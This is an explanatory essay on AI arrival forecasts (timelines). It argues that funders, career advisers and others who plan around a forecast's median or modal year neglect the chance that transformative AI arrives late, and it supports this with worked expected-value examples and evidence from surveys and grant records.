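# Why plans neglect the chance that transformative AI arrives late

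## What is an AI arrival forecast, and what do its median and most likely year mean?

Transformative AI is artificial intelligence capable enough to change civilisation on a large scale, for example by doubling the pace of science. Nobody knows when or whether it will arrive, but researchers, company heads and professional forecasters publish estimates, which people in the field call timelines. Many timelines are for a related milestone, artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Definitions of both terms vary, so a forecast date is hard to interpret without knowing which definition it uses.

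Timelines matter to funders, career advisers and governments, who have to decide what is worth starting. A doctorate takes several years, and building a new research field can take a decade or more. If AI transforms the world before such work is finished, much of the effort may come too late.

A careful AI arrival forecast is a probability distribution. The forecaster divides 100 percentage points of probability among the possible arrival years, with some set aside, if needed, for the possibility that the AI never arrives. On a graph with years along the bottom, the distribution usually looks like a hump a few years from now with a long, thin slope to the right, called the right tail.

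### Mode, median and mean

The mode, or modal year, is the single most likely year, where the forecast's curve peaks. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of how superhuman AI might come about. The year in the title was their mode, and their medians were somewhat later.

The median is the date by which the forecaster thinks arrival is 50% likely. Someone with a median of 2035 thinks arrival is about as likely after 2035 as before it. Other percentiles work the same way. The forecaster sees a 10% chance of arrival by the 10th percentile and a 10% chance that it comes after the 90th. The range between these two dates is the 80% interval, and it is easy to forget that the forecaster gives a one-in-five chance to dates outside it.

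Let T be the arrival date and F(t) the probability that T falls on or before t. The median is the date at which F reaches 0.5, the 90th percentile is the date at which it reaches 0.9, and the mode is the year in which F increases most. The mean is the average of all possible dates, weighted by probability.

In a symmetrical bell curve, the mode, median and mean are the same, so it doesn't matter which one a speaker means. Arrival forecasts are lopsided, because AI that does not exist yet cannot arrive before today but could arrive a century from now. Uncertainty about the pace of progress also stretches the curve towards later dates. Suppose a forecaster thinks that six years of work remain at the present pace, but cannot tell whether the pace will double or halve. Doubling would bring the date forward by three years, while halving would delay it by six.

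When a forecast has a long tail of late dates, the mode (the most likely year) normally comes first, then the median, then the mean. The mode is close to the earliest possible date. The median is later because half the probability must fall before it. The mean is later still because an arrival 80 years away raises the average far more than one eight years away. If a forecaster gives any probability to "never", that share has no date to enter into the average, so the mean is infinite or undefined. A forecaster who puts 20% on "never" can still have a median, though not a 90th percentile. This is one reason why forecasters in this field quote medians and hardly ever means.

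### Two forecasts from 2026

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, belongs to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that publishes its members' full distributions. In March 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord reproduced one of Kokotajlo's distributions in *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought. The distribution is for the arrival of an AI that is "at least as good as top human experts at virtually ...".

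The mode, or most likely year, in Kokotajlo's forecast is 2028. He gave only a 27% chance of arrival by the end of that year, so the AI would probably not have arrived by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some point after 2050.

Ord also divided the curve by American presidential terms. It gives a 28% chance of arrival in the current term, which ends in January 2029, 35% in the next and 13% in the one after that, which leaves 24% for everything after January 2037. These figures show how weak a summary the peak is. The cumulative probability passes 10% at some point in 2027 and reaches 28% in January 2029, so 2028 can account for at most 18%. The peak also depends on the length of the periods being compared, since the most likely year falls in the current term even though the most likely term is the next one.

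The same bands give a lower bound for the mean. If every arrival came at the earliest moment its band allows, the dates would be January 2026 for the current term, January 2029, 2033 and 2037 for the later bands, and 2050 for the final tenth. The weighted average of these dates is near the end of 2031, almost six years after January 2026. The real mean, if it exists, must be later.

Ord's own forecast has the same general shape, but Ord stretches it much further.

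| | Kokotajlo's curve, as shown in March 2026 | Ord's curve, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | Could take over the world if its goals were wrong, and is doubling the pace of science and technology |
| 10th percentile | 2027 | About 2029 (3 years away) |
| Median | 2030 | 2038 |
| 90th percentile | After 2050 | About 2126 (100 years away) |
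| Chance of arrival after January 2037 | 24% | Just over half |

Part of the eight-year gap between the medians may come from the thresholds, since Ord's requires visible effects on the world and Kokotajlo's requires only ability. The bottom row matters most for planning. Late arrival, meaning a decade or more from now, is less likely than not on Kokotajlo's curve, but not remote. On Ord's curve it is slightly more likely than not, even though Ord also gave about a one-in-five chance of arrival within five years.

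Ord gave the same median and interval again in July 2026, but Kokotajlo's figures have moved. His January median was December 2030, as listed in AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, put it about a year and a half earlier. After the group's next update, on 16 August, a reader commenting on the group's site cited a median of November 2028 for the same threshold, a mode of 2028 and a 23% chance of arrival by the end of 2027. If the reader copied the numbers correctly, the mode and median now fall in the same year, and 2028 alone holds more than a quarter of the probability.

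The August figures also assume that AI progresses as fast as is technically feasible, with no government stepping in to slow it down. The AI Futures Project decided to use this assumption in its forecasts from then on. The group had not been clear about this before, and some members had already been assuming it. A forecast of when AI will arrive, rather than how soon it could, also has to include possible delays, which can only shift probability to later dates.

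### How far forecasters differ in late 2026

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said in an interview that there is a 50% chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028 (The Decoder, *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*). On 27 November, Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reported that the median forecast of Ege Erdil, a researcher at the same company, was 2040 for full automation. Demis Hassabis, who runs the company, expects AGI within two to three years (Kanchwala, 2026, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*). These thresholds differ, so Legg and Erdil could both be right. Minimal AGI, as Legg defines it, only has to handle the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. Legg expected full AGI, which could also devise new scientific theories, three to six years later.

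Wording alone can move a forecast by decades. A 2023 survey of AI academics, cited in AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), produced a median of 2047 or 2116 for AGI depending on the definition, a difference of 69 years. Both forecasts are now old.

Some of the disagreement is real, however. When Patel asked about the chance that AI would be more competent than any human expert before 2029, Erdil put it at around 20% and Kokotajlo at more than 50%.

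### One person's uncertainty and disagreement between people

"Uncertainty" about when AI will arrive can mean how unsure one person is, measured by the width of their distribution, or how far apart different people's medians are. Listeners tend to hear about the second, because experts with medians of 2028 and 2040 make for a debate. But the gap between two medians doesn't show how wide either distribution is. Two people can share a median of 2032 while each allows for 2027 and 2070, and two others can have medians ten years apart and both be nearly certain.

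In the August update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) each forecast when an "Automated Coder" will arrive. Their forecasts can be compared directly because all three use the same model and written definition. An Automated Coder is an AI so useful for programming that the leading AI company would keep it over its human programmers if it had to choose. This is an earlier milestone than the one in Kokotajlo's curve above.

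| Forecaster | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile | Width of 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daniel Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 | 3 years |
| Brendan Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 | 23 years |
| Eli Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 | 43 years |

The three medians lie within 26 months of each other. Lifland's interval from the 10th to the 90th percentile is about 20 times as wide as that gap, and even Kokotajlo's, by far the narrowest, is wider than the gap. All three forecasts extend further after the median than before it. Kokotajlo's 10th percentile is only 10 months before his median, and his 90th is 29 months after it. Lifland's 10th percentile is 31 months before his median, and his 90th is about 41 years after it. The 10th percentiles nearly coincide, and the forecasters disagree mainly about the late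 years.

Forecasters can sometimes trace such a disagreement to specific inputs. In a comment on the April update at the AI Futures Project, Lifland explained which inputs made Kokotajlo's date for this milestone earlier than his own. At the time, the model gave June 2028 with Kokotajlo's settings and November 2029 with Lifland's. Different estimates of how fast AI's capacity for long coding tasks is growing accounted for four months of the gap. Nearly all the rest came from how long a task an AI must be able to finish, and how reliably, before it counts as an Automated Coder. So they disagreed partly about what the milestone requires, despite sharing a definition. Settling the disagreement would bring their medians together, but Lifland's forecast would still span most of those 43 years.

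Much of that width comes from allowances for what the model leaves out. In notes that the AI Futures Project published with the August forecasts, Halstead thought the model's forecast was too confident, at 70% for arrival by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. Halstead cut these to 60% and 80%, partly to allow for "unknown unknowns", and so moved probability from the near years to later ones.

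Both kinds of spread matter when someone who is not a forecaster has to settle on a view. Ord argues that lasting disagreement among informed people should widen everyone's distribution, because a narrow one leaves little chance that the others are right. That holds for a reader who has no good reason to favor one forecast, but a specialist who has found a flaw in a rival's model has less reason to widen their own distribution.

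An ordinary reader can combine these forecasts simply by averaging their probabilities. Lifland gives a 50% chance of arrival after January 2030, Halstead 40% and Kokotajlo something over 10%. Weighted equally, these average to at least a third. Averaging the three medians instead gives a date around the end of 2028, which doesn't show that a third of the probability lies more than a year later.

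Ord suspects that planners neglect the late years in much the same way, by treating the centre of the distribution, whether median or mode, as the whole forecast and ignoring the right tail. He thinks governments prepare too little for AI that comes soon, while the people most concerned with making AI go well may prepare too little for AI that comes late. A planner who ignored the years after January 2037 would be ignoring a 24% chance of arrival on Kokotajlo's March 2026 curve, and a chance of more than half on Ord's.

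## What does a plan lose when it is built on one year?

A planner who ignores a 24% chance of late arrival could lose a great deal or nothing, depending on what they would have done with the extra years. To calculate the loss, the planner needs to know v(T), the amount of good each project does if AI arrives at date T, for every possible T. For many projects, v(T) is close to a step function. It is zero if AI arrives before the project has had time to work, and a fixed amount if AI arrives afterwards. The time a project needs is its payoff horizon.

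Because nobody knows T, a project's worth today is the average of v(T) over the whole distribution, which economists call its expected value. The planner splits the future into periods, multiplies the project's value in each period by the probability that AI arrives then, and adds up the results:

Expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + p₃v₃ + …

Someone who plans for the median year replaces the sum with v(median), the project's value if AI arrives in that year. The two numbers generally differ.

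Business schools teach students about a similar mistake. *The Flaw of Averages* (Savage, 2002) describes a statistician who drowns while fording a river that is three feet deep on average. Its business example is a company that stocks 5,000 units of a perishable antibiotic each month because demand averages 5,000. In a slow month some of the stock spoils, and in a busy month the company runs out. Its average profit is therefore lower than it would be if demand were 5,000 every month.

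### Three projects and one forecast

Ord's split of Kokotajlo's March 2026 forecast by presidential term, published by Forethought, is enough for a worked example. The median, 2030, falls in the term that starts in January 2029. Suppose a funder can pay for one of three projects, with made-up payoffs in units of good:

| AI arrives | Probability | Project A | Project B | Project C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
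| Before January 2029 | 28% | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| January 2029 to January 2033 | 35% | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| January 2033 to January 2037 | 13% | 10 | 0 | 12 |
| After January 2037 | 24% | 10 | 100 | 12 |
| **Value if AI arrives in 2030** | | **10** | **0** | **12** |
| **Expected value** | | **10** | **24** | **8.64** |

Project A yields 10 no matter when AI arrives, so its value is 10 under both methods. Project B takes until January 2037 and yields 100 only if AI has not arrived by then. A funder who plans on 2030 thinks B is worthless, but a 24% chance of 100 is worth 24, more than twice as much as A.

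Planning on the median year ignores both the early risk to Project C and the late opportunity for Project B. C yields 12 if AI arrives after January 2029, so a funder who plans on 2030 counts on the full 12. But there is a 28% chance that AI arrives too early, so C's expected value is 72% of 12, or 8.64. The funder therefore ranks the projects C, A, B, when the full distribution would rank them B, A, C.

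A funder who plans on the median picks C and gets 8.64 on average when 24 was available, a loss of 15.36. Operations researchers call a very similar quantity the "value of a stochastic solution", which *Scenario-based Stochastic Constraint Programming* (2009) defines as the gain from planning with the whole distribution instead of its average. The paper distinguishes this from the value of perfect information, the further gain from knowing the future exactly.

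A funder who knew the arrival date in advance would choose A for an arrival before 2029, C for one between 2029 and 2037, and B for anything later. That would yield 32.56 on average, or 8.56 more than always choosing B. So in this example, the funder loses almost twice as much by ignoring the forecast's spread as by not knowing the date. Other payoffs would give a different ratio, but using a published distribution takes very little effort, and nobody can get a perfect forecast.

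A real planning problem shows the same pattern. *Multi-Objective Planning for Healthcare Facility Resilience* (2026) compares two ways of protecting hospitals from floods. One replaces the possible flood depths with their average and finds the cheapest plan for that average flood. The other plans for the full set of floods. When the study tests the average-depth plan against all the original floods, the plan invests far too little. This could happen if, for example, a hospital stays dry in nine scenarios and takes three metres of water in the tenth. Its average flood depth is 30 centimetres, but a barrier built for that depth would not protect it from the three-metre flood.

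Checking a plan against slightly different dates doesn't solve the problem. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare describes people who analyse a project on one forecast and then vary that forecast by, say, 10% either way. For a median four years away, 10% is about five months. Even if the funder doubled the wait, the date would move only to 2034, and B would still look worthless.

### Should the funder put everything into Project B?

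Project B has the highest expected value, but it also has a 76% chance of achieving nothing. Funders often accept such odds on single projects because they back many, and a few successes can make up for the failures. But if AI arrives in 2030, every project that needed until 2037 fails at once, so backing 20 of them gives little protection.

If half the budget buys half the good, a funder who splits the money between A and B can expect 17 units and never gets fewer than 5. The expected value is still lower than for B alone, but the split becomes the better choice if the first money spent on a project does more good than the last, as it often does, or if the funder is unwilling to risk ending up with nothing. The funder needs the whole distribution to see what the split would achieve, because someone who plans on 2030 would have no reason to give B anything.

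Ord gave a similar example in an interview, *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026). Some experts expect a volcano near a town to erupt within a year, while others expect it to take ten years or more. One year is too short to build earthworks that would divert the lava, so the town needs an evacuation plan. But if the town only plans an evacuation and the eruption takes ten years, it will have wasted time it could have used to build the earthworks. A mayor who picks one date is likely to prepare only the evacuation or only the earthworks.

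The case for B also depends on its payoff of 100, ten times that of A. Ord's evidence that slow projects can achieve this much comes partly from his own experience. In 2009 he and the philosopher William MacAskill launched Giving What We Can, which encourages people to donate much of their income to effective charities. More than 10,000 people had joined by 2026, and Ord thinks this did thousands of times as much good as giving alone would have done. But this is a founder's estimate of an unusually successful organisation, and many new organisations achieve little. The 100 has to be an average over successes and failures, so if only one such project in ten works, a success must be worth 1,000.

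### How much late probability is enough?

Suppose the chance of arrival after January 2037 is 10% instead of 24%. Project B is then worth 10% of 100, or 10, the same as A. If the chance is any smaller, A is better.

The same calculation works for any pair like this. Suppose a safe project pays *a* whenever AI arrives, and a slow one pays *b* only if AI arrives after some date *s*. The slow project is better when

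P(T > s) × b > a, or equivalently P(T > s) > a/b.

For A and B, a/b is 10%, so the funder should choose B if the forecast's 90th percentile is later than January 2037. For A and C, a/b is 83%, so the funder should choose C only if the 17th percentile is later than January 2029. On Kokotajlo's March curve, the 17th percentile is earlier than that, so A is the better choice. The median is the right percentile to check only when a/b is one half, meaning the slow project pays exactly twice as much as the safe one.

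Statisticians reach the same conclusion because the best single-number forecast depends on how errors are penalized. *Direction Augmentation in the Evaluation of Armed Conflict Predictions* (2023) gives the standard result that the best number to report is the median if the penalty grows in proportion to the size of the error, and the mean if it grows with the square of the error. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) points out that both penalties are symmetric, so a forecast that is three years too early is penalized as much as one that is three years too late. The funder's penalties are asymmetric, since wrongly choosing B loses the 10 units that A would have produced, while wrongly choosing A loses 90. Because the second loss is nine times the first, the relevant number for the funder is the 90th percentile rather than the median.

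The 10% case is worth taking seriously, because the March split is now out of date. On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately slows progress by much. They mean roughly an AI for which a company would give up even the world's best human researchers. Kokotajlo, one of the forecasters, had previously put the median for this milestone just before 2029. An earlier median doesn't determine how much probability remains after 2037, but Kokotajlo's share is probably well below 24% now.

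The August forecasts for an Automated Coder show why a median isn't enough to choose between A and B. The medians of Kokotajlo, Halstead and Lifland all fell between November 2027 and January 2030, so anyone planning on one of them would value B at zero. The percentiles that Lifland and colleagues published imply different values. If B had to pay off before an Automated Coder arrived, it would be worth less than 10 on Kokotajlo's forecast, between 10 and 20 on Halstead's, and more than 10 on Lifland's, so Kokotajlo should choose A and the other two should choose B. A project that only had to pay off before transformative AI arrived would have more time.

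Some forecasts put most of the probability late, and planning on their median makes B look too good. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reported the views of a large expert panel in spring 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. AGI was defined as an AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Assuming the panel does agree by then, the experts' median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039.

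A funder who planned on 2050 would value B at the full 100. But there is roughly a 20% chance (80% × 25%) of AGI by 2039, and most of that could fall before B pays off. On these figures, B is worth at least 60, or at least 80 if it also pays off when AGI comes after 2100 or never. The 2050 median also leaves out the 20% chance of no AGI this century. Including that chance moves the median to the late 2050s.

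However, the panel may have underestimated how fast AI is improving. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would reliably complete software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A model had already reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May.

### What the median cannot register, and why the mode is worse

Suppose the last 24% of probability in the March split all lay in the 2040s, and a forecaster then moved it to the 2100s. The median would still be 2030, because it depends only on where the first half of the probability lies. The mean would move more than 14 years later. Project B would still be worth 24, since both decades come after 2037, but the value of a project that paid 100 only if transformative AI arrived after 2060 would rise from 0 to 24.

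Some forecasts for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, span more than a century. A commenter on Ord's essay for Forethought quoted Kokotajlo's 80% interval as 2027 to 2195 and Lifland's as 2028 to 2165.

For a project that either finishes in time or fails, planning on the median rounds the chance of finishing in time to 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer. B's 24% becomes 0%, and C's 72% becomes 100%. The error can be large, but it is never more than 50 percentage points.

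Planning on the mode offers no such limit. The mode of Kokotajlo's March curve was 2028, so a funder who planned on it would expect C to fail, although C had a 72% chance of finishing in time. On any right-skewed curve, this funder would expect every project that finishes between the mode and the median to fail, even though each is more likely than not to finish in time.

With these payoffs, planning on the mode leads to a better choice than planning on the median, but only by luck. A funder who plans on the mode rejects C and picks A, which is worth 10 compared with C's 8.64. If C's payoff were 20, C would be worth 14.4, and the same funder would still reject it.

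Another reader of the Forethought essay illustrated the difference with an ordinary project. A step-by-step plan would give this reader a timeline of four months, but their best estimate was six, which allows for both predictable and unpredictable delays. The four-month version is easier for a colleague to follow and criticise, but the six-month estimate is more useful to anyone who has to plan around the finished project.

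### A book that takes five years

Ord applied this reasoning to his own work. After publishing *The Precipice*, a book about risks to humanity's survival, he thought there was no longer time to write another, but he changed his mind in the essay for Forethought. He estimates that a book takes about five years to have a real effect, including the time to plan it, find a publisher, write it and wait for people to read it. He puts the chance that transformative AI arrives within those five years at about 1 in 5. The book would therefore keep about 80% of the value it would have had if AI were not a concern, though there is a real chance that he would regret writing it.

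The result depends on the forecast, but less than one might expect. Five years from March 2026 is March 2031. Kokotajlo's curve gave at least a 50% chance of arrival by the end of 2030 and a 63% chance by January 2033, so the book would keep between 37% and 50% of its value. A writer who planned on Kokotajlo's median of 2030 would drop the book, while one who planned on Ord's median of 2038 would count on its full value and overlook the 1 in 5 risk.

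To get 80%, Ord counts the book at full value if AI arrives after five years and at no value if it arrives before. A book could do some good in its first year, but one that starts to influence people in 2031 won't have changed much by 2032, so it would have less than its full value if AI arrived soon after the five years. If most of the benefit comes from readers who spend years acting on what they read, 80% is too high.

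Even so, a 20% loss changes the decision only if the writer's next best option is worth more than 80% as much as the book. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord allowed that a five-year project might lose as much as 50% of its value, but argued that this matters little if the project would otherwise do 10 or 100 times as much good as the alternative. Few people have an option that much better than the rest. Ord guesses that when someone's best option takes five to ten years to pay off, it stays the best about half the time after allowing for AI. By that estimate, about half of these people should switch to something quicker, even before counting any extra leverage the quicker work may have if AI arrives early.

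### When one number is enough

A single date does no harm when the same option is best for every plausible arrival year. If the funder's only alternative to A were worth 8 whenever AI arrived, A would be the better choice under any forecast. The exact date also matters little when every plausible date is too soon to allow different plans. Lifland made this point in a reply to a reader of his and his colleagues' August forecasts. If his median were ten days away and Kokotajlo's were one day away, his would be ten times as far off, but much the same actions would make sense under either.

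If a project's value rises by the same amount for every year before AI arrives, one number is again enough, but it has to be the mean. Suppose a project does one unit of good each year from January 2026 until AI arrives. Someone who planned on Kokotajlo's March median would expect between four and five units. But the mean wait under his curve is at least 5.9 years, so the project's expected total is at least 5.9 units. If AI might never arrive, there is no usable mean, and the planner has to decide how many years to count.

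A funder choosing between A and B needs to know only the chance that transformative AI arrives after January 2037. The forecaster has to supply that number, because a median of 2030 is compatible with any chance from zero to almost 50%.

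## Do funders, career advisers and governments neglect late arrival?

It is hard to tell whether real planners ever look up the chance of late arrival, because few of them publish the reasoning that connects a forecast to a decision. The evidence is limited to policy statements, one survey, some grant totals and accounts from people who have watched others plan.

People can prepare for early arrival without neglecting late arrival. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord argued that people should specialise. Someone who can do something useful this year should do it, and someone with a rare chance to build an institution over a decade should take it. The community only has to make sure that somebody is working on each plausible period. By this standard, a hundred people preparing for AI that arrives by 2030 may all be making the right choice. Late arrival is neglected if almost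 nobody prepares for it, or if people reject slow projects that they would have chosen had they taken late arrival into account.

### 80,000 Hours and "AGI by 2030"

80,000 Hours is a nonprofit that advises people on how to do good with their careers. In March 2025 it announced in *We're shifting our strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that it would put its proactive effort into helping people work on AGI. Staff would do little or no research into careers unrelated to AI, and such jobs would have to meet a higher standard to appear on its job board. Older articles would stay online.

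In the original announcement, 80,000 Hours said only that AGI by 2030 was "plausible", a much weaker claim than a prediction. An event with a 20% chance can be plausible and worth reorganising for. The organisation called the change a bet that might not work out, and defended it as the right choice in expectation. An adviser who thought AGI would probably arrive in the 2040s could make the same choice if work on AI was still the most valuable thing to recommend.

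The advice to readers is closer to median fixation, which means planning only for the median or most likely year. 80,000 Hours suggested that people check whether their actions matched their "best-guess timelines", and whether they should choose work that has its effect sooner. A best guess can be a whole distribution, but many readers will take it to mean a single year. Someone whose best guess is 2030 would then drop a project that finishes in 2032, even if they gave AGI a 45% chance of arriving after 2032. 80,000 Hours did not also suggest checking what a plan would achieve if AGI came late.

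The announcement kept the 2030 date through January 2026. 80,000 Hours then replaced it with "within the next decade" and added a footnote saying that it still considered AGI by 2030 plausible but now thought arrival between 2030 and 2035 more likely. It gave neither period more than half the probability.

This correction barely constrains the probability of late arrival. It is consistent with a forecast of 40% for arrival by 2030, 45% for the next five years and 15% for everything later, and also with 10%, 15% and 75% for the same periods. Someone with the first forecast might reasonably ignore Project B, the slow project in the worked example, but someone with the second certainly should not. The footnote does imply that a project finishing by 2030 has a better than even chance of finishing before AGI, so a reader who gave up such a project in 2025 because of the old wording may have done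 so too easily.

Some readers objected when 80,000 Hours announced the change. One worried that it would be harder for people to enter fields such as nuclear security and biosecurity, which might matter a lot even if AI arrived within five years. A staff member replied that the organisation could either focus on AI and the possibility of early AGI, or cover more problems and take "less of a stance on timelines". Staff therefore knew that a narrower focus committed them to a view about timing. They also expected that people who doubted that AI would have a big impact in the next few decades could keep using the older material.

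### Todd's three scenarios

A year later, Benjamin Todd, one of the organisation's co-founders, explicitly included late arrival in his advice. In a May 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours about his new book on careers, he described three scenarios that differ in when AI will be able to do AI research by itself, which could speed up all later progress.

| Scenario | What happens | Who should plan for it, on Todd's advice |
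|---|---|---|
| Fast | AI automates AI research within a couple of years, and AGI follows in perhaps 2028 to 2030 | People with established careers, who gain less by waiting |
| Slower | Bottlenecks and slower growth in computing power delay automated AI research until the early 2030s | Most younger people |
| Plateau | Current methods stop working or become too expensive, and progress stalls, possibly for several decades | No particular group |

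Todd weighed two arguments about which scenario to plan for. One is that AI would be most dangerous if it came soon, while the world is least prepared, so everyone should act as if it will. The other is that a student who has just started college can do very little by 2029, but might be able to help 10 or even 100 times as much after ten years of working their way up in government. Todd's compromise was to plan for a date somewhat later than the fast scenario, when the falling value of each contribution offsets a person's growing ability to help.

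The crossing point is a loose description, because the curves for ability and the value of a contribution have different units and could cross anywhere. A person's impact is closer to the product of the two, which is highest when ability stops growing faster, in percentage terms, than the value of a contribution falls. The planner then has to multiply by the probability that AI hasn't arrived yet, which affects how much weight the late years get.

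Todd's example suggests a later date than his advice does. A student who enters government in 2026 will have ten years' experience in 2036, which in the slower scenario is several years after AI research becomes automated. Most of the tenfold gain would therefore come too late in that scenario, unless there was a long delay between automated research and AI that transforms the world.

By the rule for choosing between Projects A and B, a student who could help ten times as much in 2036 should wait if the chance of arrival after then is above 10%. For a hundredfold gain, the threshold is 1%. These thresholds assume that the student achieves nothing in the meantime, which favours acting now, and that a contribution is worth as much in 2036 as today, which favours waiting. If contributions lost half their value by 2036, the threshold for a tenfold gain would rise only to 20%. Some students should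 probably plan for the plateau, although Todd directs them to the slower scenario.

Still, Todd doesn't treat the median as the forecast. He told listeners to ask how likely each scenario is and how much more they could contribute by waiting, and he rejected the idea that nothing beyond three years matters.

Other career advice favours much shorter plans. In the summer of 2026, a blogger writing about careers in AI policy said that spending six years on a doctorate before doing anything useful "seems insane" for someone who expects superintelligence. The blogger thought AI would probably be able to automate AI research in around four years, with about a 10% chance within one, and told readers to plan a few months at a time. A six-year doctorate started in 2026 would end in 2032. Whether starting one is a mistake depends on the chance that transformative AI arrives after 2032 and on how much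 more the student could do with the degree, and the four-year estimate is not enough to work out either of these.

### Do people plan around their median year?

Advice shows what people hear, not what they do. For behaviour, there is only testimony, but some of it is specific.

A commenter on Ord's essay *Broad Timelines* on the forum LessWrong reported having "frequently heard good rationalists talk as though the median is the estimate". Rationalists here belong to an online community that tries to reason carefully about probability, so they are among the people least likely to make this mistake out of ignorance.

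The leader of PauseAI US, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, said that people who came to her for career advice would tell her a PhD was obviously out of the question. She also described people giving up projects that might not do most of their good until 2029, then spending months looking for something faster and ending up with something worse. She thought they believed that work had to be finished by the median date or it wouldn't count.

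This belief is mistaken because AI may well arrive after the median, and because a project can do good before it is finished. She had organised students while at Harvard, and pointed out that a doctoral student has a flexible schedule, some authority and plenty of potential recruits nearby. For someone who uses those years well, a PhD has some value before graduation, whereas the step function in the worked example counts none until then.

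However, she campaigns for a movement that needs people to turn up to protests, which gives her a reason to think they are leaving too early. She called the 2029 example hypothetical, and said she had based it on people in her own movement who thought protests took too long and wanted to go viral on social media instead.

Agreement from one of her critics therefore carries more weight. The critic strongly disagreed that the community already knows what it needs, and listed decisions that better forecasts would improve, including when philanthropists should spend their money and whether to go to graduate school. But the critic agreed that people plan too much around a median year and would make better choices if they used a full distribution. Another participant, who was working on 80,000 Hours' new AI guide, agreed that many people should build their influence into the 2030s despite the risk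 of being too late, and promised to try to get this across in the guide.

Ord's decision not to write a second book, which he later reversed, is a first-hand example of neglecting late arrival, and it shows that even people who understand probability well can make this mistake. We don't know how often it happens. The people who report it belong to overlapping circles, several were responding to an argument they already liked, and nobody has counted the people who considered late arrival and chose a fast project anyway.

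### A survey without the late years

The nearest thing to data on the views of this community's leaders comes from the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival. In February 2026 the organisers surveyed attendees about AGI, and 59 agreed to make their answers public. The survey defined AGI as AI able to fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, doing them better and more cheaply than people. Because this definition includes manual work, some respondents gave later dates than they would have for office work alone.

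The organisers asked for the year by which AGI was 50% likely. An optional question, which 48 people answered, asked for the 25% year.

| | 25% year | 50% year |
|---|---|---|
| Median answer | 2030 | 2033 |
| Middle half of answers | 2028 to 2031 | 2031 to 2036 |
| Earliest and latest answers | 2026 and 2040 | 2027 and 2045 |

There was no question about any later percentile. Two respondents could both give the median answers, 2030 and 2033, even if one had a 90th percentile of 2037 and the other had one of 2100. The first would have little reason to support a project that produces benefits in 2040, but the second might have a very good reason.

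The 50% column shows how far the leaders' medians differ, not the range of dates on which they think AGI could arrive.

The answers give a rough minimum for the average probability the group assigns to late arrival. Of the respondents, 73% put their 50% year no later than 2035. The other 27%, or 16 people, gave 2036 or later, so they see at least about a 50% chance of arrival after January 2037. Even if everyone else gave it no chance, the group's average would be about 14%. The true average could be more than half, because someone whose 50% year is 2033 can put almost half their probability after 2037. Also asking for respondents' 75% or 90% year would have narrowed this range.

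The survey also asked where the community should put more or less effort. The organisers compared respondents whose 50% year was 2032 or earlier with those who gave a later year. The early group leaned towards spending more on preventing a takeover by misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend. The later group leaned substantially towards spending less. A respondent's 50% year is therefore related to what they want to fund, though not necessarily because they plan around it. Respondents with earlier dates also tended to see a higher risk of catastrophe, which could explain some of the difference.

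None of this shows how leaders choose between fast and slow projects, because the questions sorted work by type of risk and by field. The invitations may have favoured people who already agreed with each other, but even a representative sample would have left this gap. The memos that attendees wrote for the meeting are some evidence against median fixation, because the organisers report broad agreement among them that being ready for several futures matters more than predicting which one will arrive.

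### Funders spend faster, but on what?

Grant records could be better evidence than stated beliefs, since they show which projects a funder chose. In *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder, reported committing $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024. The total rose to $351 million in 2025 and is on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

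The head of this work gave two main reasons for the increase. The first was that transformative AI might arrive within a few years. The second, which doesn't depend on early arrival, was that a wave of new donations might soon reach the field, and the field would need larger organisations to use the money well. Organisations take time to hire and grow, so money is worth more to them now than in two years.

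Coefficient Giving also has an explicit policy on timing. In 2025 it set up a team to work out what to do if transformative AI arrives within the next few years. Its other AI teams specialise by subject and, in its words, "hedge across different possible timelines". The head of the programme thinks most of the work is worth doing even if transformative AI arrives late. If the grants match this description, the largest funder in this part of the field is planning for more than one possible arrival year.

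The totals can't confirm it, because Coefficient Giving doesn't split them by the arrival date each grant is meant for. The length of a grant and the speed of its approval are poor substitutes. The research lab Redwood Research is due to receive more than $70 million over two years, and the forecasting and data group Epoch AI $68 million over three, but both could still be doing useful work in the 2040s. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve $10 million for a new institute that would encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety, but the institute could take years to have much effect.

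Shorter timelines have changed how Coefficient Giving looks for projects. In *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, its staff explain that they now spend more time identifying gaps and recruiting people to fill them. This takes much more staff time per dollar granted, so they closed an open call for applications. If the staff mainly look for work that is needed soon, someone with a good ten-year project has lost one way of getting their attention.

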